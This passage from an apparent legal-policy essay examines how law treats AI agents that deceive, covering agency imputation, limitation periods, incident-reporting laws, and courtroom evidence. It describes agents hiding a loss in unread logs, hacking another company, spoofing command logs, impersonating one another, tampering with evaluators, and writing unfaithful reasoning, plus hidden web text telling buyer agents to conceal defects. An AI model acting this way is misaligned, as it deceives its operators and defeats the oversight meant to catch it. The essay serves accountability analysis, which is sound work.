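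A dealer that replaces its salesman with software may therefore avoid liability for fraud, because a program is not a legal agent. For contracts, Gervais and Nay locate the intent in the decision to use the program. That doesn't help Priya much, because the decision to use sales software shows that the dealer wanted to sell vans but doesn't show that it knew this one leaked.

The dealer could still be reckless. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement made in honest belief is not fraud, however careless, but that one made without caring whether it is true can be. A dealer that knew its agent often invented answers and let it keep describing vans would risk liability for fraud. A manager who deleted the repair bill so that the agent would call the van dry would commit ordinary fraud. DeMott compares misleading your own legal agent like this to handing a buyer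 a catalogue you know is wrong, and the comparison suits a chatbot even better. Scienter is also not hard to prove where people chose the deception, as Amazon alleged when it accused Perplexity of disguising its shopping assistant.

If Priya can't prove fraud, she has other claims. This is roughly what she could recover under American law:

| Claim | What she must prove about the dealer's state of mind | Damages |
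|---|---|---|
| Fraud | It knew the answer was false or was reckless | $20,000 in most states, perhaps with punitive damages |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It was careless about what its agent told buyers | $15,000 |
| Innocent misrepresentation, where a state recognises it | Nothing | $15,000 |
| Breach of warranty | Nothing | $20,000 |

The $20,000 is the difference in value between the van she was promised and the van she got, and the $15,000 is the difference between the price she paid and the value of the van she got. She may also be able to return the van for a refund.

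Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. On the same basis, Priya would argue that a careful dealer would have checked its agent's answers against its own files. Her warranty claim is simpler, because a seller's factual statement about goods can become a promise in the contract. The dealer cannot defend itself by saying that it authorised its agent to make only true statements. DeMott explains that this argument fails even for a human legal agent. It would be harder to sue over a bluff, such as the budget ceilings that Gervais and Nay's negotiating agents invented, because courts often treat talk about price limits as ordinary bargaining.

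Priya might therefore get as much from a warranty claim as from a fraud claim. It still matters that software cannot commit fraud, because a seller can often exclude warranties by selling goods "as is", and contracting out of fraud is much harder. Victims of fraud can also sometimes win punitive damages, which are important if a company's agent tells the same small lie to thousands of people who would never bother to sue.

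In English law, by contrast, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires a party that induced a contract by a false statement to pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, until the contract was made. The dealer would struggle to prove this, because nobody there had any belief about whether the van leaked. The lack of any human belief therefore helps the victim here, although it would hurt them in a fraud claim.

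Consumer law often doesn't require proof of intent. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under that federal statute, but most states have similar laws that allow them to sue. Some of these state laws require proof of the company's knowledge for certain claims. They would probably help Priya, but often wouldn't help a company that bought ten vans for its business.

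### Secrets kept from the operator

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires a human legal agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the job, unless the legal agent owes someone else a duty to keep them secret. An operator can instruct an AI agent to do the same, but has no legal claim against the AI agent if it fails to.

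The law also protects outsiders when a legal agent fails to report something. Imputation treats the principal as knowing what the legal agent knows, even if the agent never passed it on. Section 5.03 extends imputation to facts that the agent had reason to know, but limits it to facts material to the agent's duties. In another of DeMott's examples, Isabella hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. He discovers that a woman called Maisie has an unregistered claim over the land, but says nothing because he will lose his commission if Isabella withdraws. Isabella buys the land subject to Maisie's claim, as if she had known about it.

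Similar rules can bind ordinary homeowners. The American Law Institute (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The federal appeals court held that those terms, including a requirement to settle disputes by arbitration, bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for a legal agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only the agent's own purposes or somebody else's. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes this as conduct "entirely adverse to the principal". Bernard's wish for a commission is not enough, because he still got Isabella her land and she had agreed to pay him that way. But if the seller had bribed Bernard to keep quiet about Maisie, Isabella would not be treated as knowing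 what he knew. The exception does not apply if an outsider dealt with the principal in good faith through the legal agent, or if the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

If courts applied these rules to AI agents, whether an operator was treated as knowing what its agent concealed would depend largely on why the agent concealed it. An agent that hides a problem in order to complete its task resembles Bernard protecting his commission, so the operator would be treated as knowing about the problem. But an agent that secretly spends the operator's money on its own project is acting against the operator. A seller could also do the equivalent of bribing a buyer's agent by hiding text on its website that instructs visiting AI agents not to mention a defect. If the buyer's agent obeyed, the seller should not be able to argue that the buyer knew about the defect.

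It is harder to decide whether courts should apply the rules at all. The best argument for applying them is that operators would otherwise benefit from ignorance. DeMott points out that a principal who could disown a legal agent's knowledge would keep the profits from good deals and disclaim the bad ones. A company could likewise choose an AI agent that rarely reported bad news and set it to erase its notes every night. The law does not charge a principal with what a human agent has truly forgotten, but DeMott prefers courts to presume that agents remember what they learned recently, since it is tempting to forget inconvenient facts. Courts should be at least as suspicious of a company that sets its software to delete its records.

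Imputation has also never required the principal to be at fault. Treating a company as knowing everything in its agents' notes would be alarming in a criminal trial, but in civil cases principals already bear this risk when they employ people.

However, DeMott justifies imputation partly by the control that principals have over those who work for them. Isabella chose Bernard, instructed him and decided how to pay him. An operator chooses and instructs an AI agent, but the agent's tendency to hide failures probably comes from its training, which the developer controlled. The operator may also have asked for honest reports and received false ones. Searching the agent's notes might not help, since the agent could have written them to mislead.

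These arguments can lead to different answers in different cases. Imputation seems fair when an outsider like Priya dealt with the company through its AI agent, because the company put the agent in that position and she could not check what information it had. The case for imputation is weaker when the outsider had no dealings with the agent and only benefits from the operator's ignorance.

Some disputes can be resolved without imputation. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law on automated contracts, a company can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it. If Priya emails the dealer's designated address to return the van, and the AI agent hides her message, she has still given notice.

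### A loss hidden for five years

Knowledge can also determine whether somebody has sued in time. Suppose a dairy uses an AI agent to pay its bills. In March 2027, a haulage company mistakenly overcharges the dairy by $600,000. The agent pays, then notices the error. It has instructions to keep transport costs within budget, so it spreads the loss across other accounts and records this in a log that nobody reads. A new auditor finds the log in March 2032.

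If the dairy has three years to sue the haulier, its deadline depends on when those three years start and whether the court treats the dairy as knowing what the agent knew.

| When the three years start | Deadline without imputation | Deadline with imputation |
|---|---|---|
| When the loss happens | March 2030: too late | March 2030: too late |
| When the dairy discovers the loss | March 2035: in time | March 2030: too late |
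| When the dairy discovers the loss or reasonably should have | June 2032 if a proper audit would have found it in June 2029: three months left | March 2030: too late |

If the limitation period starts when the loss occurs, it does not matter what anyone knew. Under a discovery rule, the period starts when the claimant learns of the loss, so the outcome depends on whether the agent's knowledge is imputed to the dairy. The haulier would argue that the dairy "discovered" the overcharge in 2027 because its agent did.

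The adverse-interest exception has the strange result that the dairy would be better off with an agent that betrayed it than with an overeager one. The agent was trying to meet the dairy's budget, so it resembles Bernard and its knowledge would count as the dairy's. If it had instead helped the haulier steal the $600,000 in return for computing power for its own project, the exception would probably apply and the dairy could sue.

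A court could avoid this by looking at the purpose of imputation, which is to stop principals from taking risks at an outsider's expense. The dairy gained nothing from not knowing that it had lost money, and the haulier did not rely on anything the agent knew. The fairest approach is the one in the last row without imputation, which gives the dairy extra time only if it took reasonable care to check its accounts. What counts as reasonable would depend on how good AI agents had become at hiding things. An annual audit that would catch a dishonest bookkeeper might not be enough for a system that can make every account agree.

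The dairy might also sue the company that sold it the AI agent. DeMott explains that when a principal sues a human legal agent, the agent cannot use imputation to defeat the claim. The seller of an AI agent is in a different legal position, but it would be equally unfair to let the seller argue that the dairy knew about the loss because the product had recorded it, when the product had also hidden it from the dairy.

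Concealment can also help an operator's victims, because English law delays the start of the limitation period if the defendant or the defendant's agent deliberately concealed a relevant fact. In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a lender had not told a customer that more than 95% of what she paid for insurance on her loan was commission. She could sue many years later because the lender had deliberately kept this from her, but the UK Supreme Court held that recklessness would not have been enough. Suppose the dairy's software agent had overcharged the dairy's customers in 2027 and hidden it. If "agent" in the statute means a legal agent, the software does not count, and nobody deliberately concealed the overcharge. The customers might then lose their claims because software, rather than a person, hid the facts.

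Under the American doctrine of "adverse domination", courts may pause the deadline for a company to sue its own managers while the wrongdoers control it, because they are unlikely to let it sue them. The doctrine could be useful if an AGI ran most of a business and hid its conduct from the few remaining humans. But some deadlines apply regardless of what anybody knew. The EU's Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew or should have known the relevant facts, but their rights normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, so they would usually lose their claim if a system hid a defect for longer than that.

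### Models that deceive their developers

California was the first US state to pass a law that deals directly with AI models that deceive their makers. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

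Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased "catastrophic risk". This is the risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That single incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

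One part of this definition covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Regulators can therefore ask what crime a person would have committed, without deciding whether a model can have a guilty mind or commit a crime. They may still have to infer a purpose from the model's behaviour, because theft by false pretences requires intent.

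The July 2026 intrusion was an early test of the law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition to the intrusion soon after OpenAI disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had hidden their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not an attack on another company, so the exclusion for tests probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted that an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

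OpenAI's August report strengthened the case for treating the episode as a critical safety incident, because it confirmed that some agents had tried to alter the records of their actions. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents also stole OpenAI's credentials on 19 July and tampered with its cloud systems, apparently to influence the automated systems that evaluated them. That is much closer to subverting a developer's controls than the attack on Hugging Face was. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but the statute does not require a human to be fooled, so deceiving automated monitors could be enough.

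California's government nevertheless said that the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called it a mistake to adopt this narrower version after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. The last part of the definition is hard to apply. Hundreds of agents that recruit one another, break into a company and tamper with records arguably show an increased risk of something much worse, but a developer's lawyers will rarely want to be the first to interpret the definition that way.

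New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition but sets a different reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that it has happened, or after learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it has. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The second trigger matters when information is scattered across a company. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If this had been a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and, if New York's law had been in force, no later than 23 July there. But OpenAI's staff had found evidence of a serious compromise of an internal service on 4 July. If those facts had supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, New York's deadline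 would have been 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the tests. That is doubtful, because the July outage did not obviously involve deception. Still, New York's wording would make it harder for a developer to delay a report until somebody senior had connected the facts.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents mainly by harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an incident in which a model deceives its developer without causing such harm is not automatically covered. A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

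| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception with no harm yet | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Not a separate category of incident |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Deciding that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware that the model was involved, under the code |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
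| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. Most of the July agents ran on an unreleased research model, so much of what happened might fall outside the EU duty. California and New York have no such exclusion, and both require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

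### Reporting what the developer knows

All these deadlines start when a developer learns something, and a deceptive model can influence what the developer learns. A model that deceived its developer perfectly would generate no reports. Suppose two developers each have models that commit 20 reportable acts of deception a year. One has excellent monitoring and catches 16, while the other catches two. A regulator that counted reports would think the careful developer's models were eight times as dangerous.

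The penalties do little to correct this. A developer risks a fine if it hides an incident it has found, but has nothing to report if it never looks. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report unexpected behaviour and safety failures even when their significance is unclear, because reporting should help establish whether an incident was deceptive or dangerous. That rule would have covered the July intrusion, and perhaps the alarms before it, but it would still depend on somebody noticing the problem.

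SB 53 gives large developers some reason to look for concealment. They must publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage the risk of models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. If a model cheats on its safety tests and the developer announces that it is safe, the developer therefore needs to have had reasonable grounds for trusting the tests, as well as an honest belief in what it said. This works much like negligent misrepresentation, so the state can penalise a developer that trusted the tests unreasonably without proving scienter.

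The law also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even against their employer's wishes. This helps when an engineer has noticed a danger that the leadership has ignored, but not when the model has concealed the danger from the engineer as well.

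A direct duty to monitor would address more of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to monitor the July tests. Illinois has passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls for governments to be able to check what developers tell them. An auditor has less reason than a developer to overlook bad news, though a model that can deceive a developer may also be able to deceive an auditor.

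Victims are another source of information, which a model inside a developer's network may be less able to control. KQED points out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state only "may" review their reports, while it must review those from developers. A victim might not know that an AI system was responsible, or whose system it was. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the victims did not notice the attack at all.

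## How a court could find out what happened

Suppose a jury has to decide whether Colin, a warehouse manager, deliberately hid a stock shortage. Nobody can see into his mind, so the lawyers rely on other evidence. A colleague saw him moving boxes the night before an audit. He texted a friend that the auditors never check the back row. His bonus depended on the stock figures. In the witness box he has to explain all this to a hostile lawyer, and he could go to prison for lying.

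If an AI agent had run the warehouse, each kind of evidence would have a rough equivalent.

| Evidence about Colin | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| His conduct | Logs of its actions | The operator or the developer |
| His messages | Its chain of thought | The developer |
| His answers under cross-examination | Its behaviour when researchers run it again | The developer |
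| His motive | What its training rewarded, and perhaps its internal workings | The developer |

The companies most likely to be defendants control almost all the evidence about an AI agent. Colin's employer would also hold some of the evidence about him, but the jury could still hear from Colin.

### Action logs

A log can show what commands an agent ran, what files it opened and what systems it contacted. Yao would make logs the main evidence in compensation claims, because they can show where an agent left its assigned task without anyone having to work out what the user or the model was thinking. In one of Yao's cases, from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let the agent write blog posts and had not read this one, and a good log could confirm both points.

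However, agents can falsify logs. METR found that in the July 2026 intrusion, some agents learned to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Setting up this trick left traces, so an investigator could tell that later entries might be false, but not necessarily what the agent had done. Agents also impersonated one another on the message board, so the name on a message was weak proof of who had sent it until they developed a way to sign messages cryptographically.

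Investigators can guard against falsified records by comparing records from different systems. METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had posted each one. Records held by outsiders are even better, because an agent that can falsify its own log may be unable to change its victim's.

A company can also influence what a court concludes by choosing which logs to disclose, even if it alters none of them. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 that it had found with a simpler search for use of the message board, and METR revised its account significantly as it received more data. A claimant should therefore ask for both the documents and an explanation of how the defendant chose them.

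### Chain of thought

Colin might have moved the boxes to tidy up, and only his text message makes the move look like concealment. An agent's chain of thought can explain an ambiguous act in the same way. The July agents noted that the attack was outside their task. Those notes are fairly credible because the agents that tampered with records of their actions made little apparent effort to disguise their reasoning.

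American hearsay rules would probably not keep such notes out of court. These rules exclude many out-of-court statements because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that hearsay law probably does not apply to AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, a machine's notes may then be easier to admit than a person's because nobody can question the machine. The party offering the notes would still have to show that they were genuine, perhaps by calling an engineer to explain how the system recorded them.

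Jurors might trust the notes too much. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. These models date from early 2025. The test may also be too strict, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never names it.

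Written reasoning can also make misconduct harder to spot. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the checker did worse. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped to catch problems, so a court shouldn't ignore such reasoning. But a juror might be swayed by a plausible explanation that accompanies a bad act.

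Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence was fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Lawsuits could make it more fragile, because a developer that loses a case over its model's notes has a reason to train the next model to write less revealing ones. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

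Developers decide who may read their models' full reasoning and how. For a time, OpenAI asked the Institute to process this reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the Institute said made its evaluations less effective. A court that accepted such a condition would let the defendant choose which models could be used to analyze the evidence.

### Running the model again

Researchers can restart a copy of a model from a chosen moment, change one fact, and see what it does. Lawyers have no such way to find out what Colin would have done the night before the audit if no bonus had been at stake. When Anthropic ran this kind of test on Mythos 5, it learned more from how the copies acted than from what the model had written about its beliefs.

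The results are rates. If 30 of 100 copies hide missing stock when meeting a target depends on it, and only two do so when nothing depends on it, the target is probably the reason. But the court would still have to infer why one agent acted as it did on one night from how its copies tend to behave.

Copies might also behave differently because they are in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models notice signs of an artificial test and adapt to what developers expect. In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI found that they wrote about being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. Exame reports that the range was 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding sessions.

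The July intrusion would be very hard to repeat. An expert would have to rebuild the message board, imitate Hugging Face's servers and start hundreds of agents. The expert would also need the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

### Looking inside the model

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and the Law Commission notes that even a model's developers find it difficult to know why it produced a particular output. Researchers can train a "probe", a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany something of interest, such as false statements. A probe might reveal deception that doesn't appear in the log or the chain of thought.

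However, even a fairly accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, and a probe detects 90% of lies but also flags 5% of honest statements:

- Lies it flags: 90% × 100 = 90
- Honest statements it flags: 5% × 9,900 = 495
- Share of flagged statements that are lies: 90 ÷ 585 = about 15%

The probe's output would help an investigator decide where to look, but it would not prove that any particular statement was a lie, because the probe might be reacting to something else, such as uncertainty or fiction. American courts have generally been wary of lie detectors for people, and they have at least as much reason to be wary of probes. Yao thinks that research on models' internal workings cannot yet provide the proof a court needs.

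Training records may be better evidence of something like a motive. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its research model for cheating, which helps explain why the agents cheated. But an outside expert needs the developer's permission or a court order to see those records, and also to see the model's internal numbers unless the developer has published them.

### The cost of reading the record

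Even accurate and complete records may be too long to use. METR had about 1,300 transcripts. If each contained a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to read them all.

The three investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

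A defendant's lawyer would ask how often the AI readers were wrong. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to use reliable methods and apply them reliably, including when the expert relies on AI. An investigator who could not give an error rate might have trouble meeting that standard.

A large company could perhaps afford such an investigation, but somebody with a $5,000 claim could not. A 2024 document from the Council of the EU warns that the opacity of AI can make it "prohibitively expensive" for victims to prove their claims.

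### Deleted records

In American federal courts, a party that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If the party fails to do so and the lost records cannot be restored or replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the missing records. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party, or decide the whole case against it, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the records and was not just grossly careless.

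OpenAI erased one message board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so OpenAI probably had no duty to preserve the board for a lawsuit over the attack. That changed by 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI would have risked sanctions if it had then deleted the transcripts or the research model.

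Now suppose the warehouse agent deletes its own logs to make its results look better. Rule 37(e) depends on what the party intended, and the party is the company. No employee wanted the logs to disappear, and the agent deleted them to meet a target, not to win a lawsuit. The judge could probably repair the harm to the claimant but could not tell the jurors to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the company. Even to have the harm repaired, the claimant would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the logs, perhaps because it kept the only copy where the agent could reach it. Some of the July agents could delete log files in their own workspaces but realised that the main record was elsewhere, so separate storage is possible.

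Routine deletion may be a bigger problem. A company that deletes an agent's chains of thought after 30 days does not breach any duty to preserve evidence if it has no reason to expect a claim. If an agent hides a loss for a year, the evidence of how it did so will often be gone before anyone discovers the loss.

### American proposals on AI evidence

American rulemakers have focused on AI output that serves as expert opinion. Suppose the warehouse's owner wants to use an AI system's report concluding that the agent hid the stock, and the only witness is the technician who ran the system. Rule 702's reliability standards might not apply, because no expert is testifying. The proposed Rule 707 would apply those standards to the report. It would matter less for the agent's logs, which mostly record events, not opinions.

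The first draft, published in August 2025, applied to all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports objections that the draft could cover ordinary surveillance footage and that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. Experts also need information from vendors, but National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that vendors are reluctant to reveal their error rates, training data and validation studies.

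In May 2026, Furman's committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

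The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on convincing fakes, which could matter if an AI agent forged a company's records. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, a party challenging a document would first have to offer some evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other party would then have to prove that the document was probably genuine, which is more than the present rules require. The committee has not published this draft for comment.

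At an October hearing on both proposals, experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) suggests that the committee may be split over fakes because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a challenge of this kind. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. American judges will therefore have to manage with the existing rules for some years. In Ontario, by contrast, a rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system, training methods and prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

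### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU has done more for claimants, though only in cases about defective products. Its Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, as a correction in May 2026 confirmed. A claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help anyone who had to work through 1,300 transcripts.

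Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. But the court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court will presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

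Some claims will remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

EU judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. A court could treat any pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. This reasoning suits AI agents well because copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

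The following case shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Nora, in Cork, buys an AI agent to run her heating. While she is away one cold week in January 2028, the heating goes off for nine hours and a pipe burst causes €30,000 of damage. The agent may have switched the heating off to meet an energy-saving target and recorded it as on, or the boiler, made by another company, may have failed by itself. The evidence before the court makes these explanations equally likely. The agent's full log would probably show which is correct. The court has ordered the developer to disclose the log, but the developer supplies only a summary.

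| Rule | Who must prove what | Result when the evidence is 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | Nora must show that a defect in the agent probably caused the damage | Nora gets nothing |
| The Directive's presumptions | The developer must show that the agent probably was not defective or did not cause the damage | Nora gets €30,000 |

The result would be less certain if the developer had routinely deleted the log before Nora complained. The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the developer might not have breached it. Nora could argue that her claim was excessively difficult to prove, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. If "likely" means more than 50%, she would lose. Under the Directive, developers could therefore benefit from keeping fewer logs, unless another law requires them to keep more.

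Developers can object that presumptions punish those who were careful. A developer might test its agent thoroughly, sell a safe product and still have to pay, because it cannot explain its model's behaviour any better than Nora can.

But someone has to lose when the evidence is uncertain. Imagine 100 cases like Nora's in which the evidence is evenly balanced and the agent caused the damage in 50. Whichever side bears the burden of proof, courts will decide 50 cases wrongly. If claimants bear it, 50 people with good claims get nothing, and if developers bear it, they pay 50 people they owe nothing. EU lawmakers favoured claimants because "manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", as quoted in the National Law Review. Developers can also reduce the number of mistakes by keeping better logs, which Nora cannot do. If the full log showed that the agent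 never touched her heating, the developer could produce it and win.

The objection is stronger when a developer has kept and disclosed everything and the model's behaviour still can't be explained. The developer might then pay for damage that its product did not cause, and better records would not have helped. A court can limit this risk by requiring solid evidence before it accepts that a defect was likely, but the stricter the requirement, the less the presumption will help people like Nora.

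## Which rules could be changed, and for whom

Under current US law, a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone of hacking over the July 2026 intrusion, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but courts are reluctant to make careless people pay for purely financial losses. Lawmakers could close these gaps by changing the rules for the people behind AI systems, or by placing legal duties on the systems themselves. A useful test of each proposal is to apply it to the July intrusion and ask who would be liable, for what, and what a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to prove.

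### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it in Congress. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright analysed it. The similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

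The Hawley–Murphy bill has one test for developers and another for operators, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarises it:

- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its AI agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.

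OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. The first half of the developer test would be easy to prove, since OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well they could hack. The trial would be about safeguards. OpenAI would say that it kept the agents in a sandbox and had a good reason for switching off the usual filters. The prosecutor would point to the alarm of 27 June, the outage of 4 July and the monitoring software that OpenAI did not run. The prosecutor would not have to prove that OpenAI wanted or expected a break-in at Hugging Face.

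"Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, which is an unusual basis for a serious crime. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", so an executive might go to prison for failing to realise what a model could do. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes the bill more narrowly, saying prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The difference would matter a great deal to a small company that adapted somebody else's model and never tested it for hacking, but hardly at all to OpenAI, which knew its agents were capable of crimes.

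The operator test depends on whose recklessness counts. The bill's summary refers to an agent recklessly causing the damage, while Hawley describes users as liable when they deploy an agent "in a reckless way". Suppose a chain of gyms licenses an AI agent to repair its booking system, and the agent breaks into a rival's server to copy some code. If the agent's recklessness counts, the chain could be guilty even though it had no idea the agent might do this, and a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. If the chain's own recklessness counts, the prosecutor must show that it ignored a risk it knew about, and would probably pursue the developer instead.

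In the July case, the agents' notes and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests so soon after the outage provide some evidence for both readings.

The gym chain's contract could also affect who pays a civil judgment. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A term like that might require the gyms to pay instead of the developer, though a contract can't transfer a prison sentence.

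### Failing to prevent a crime

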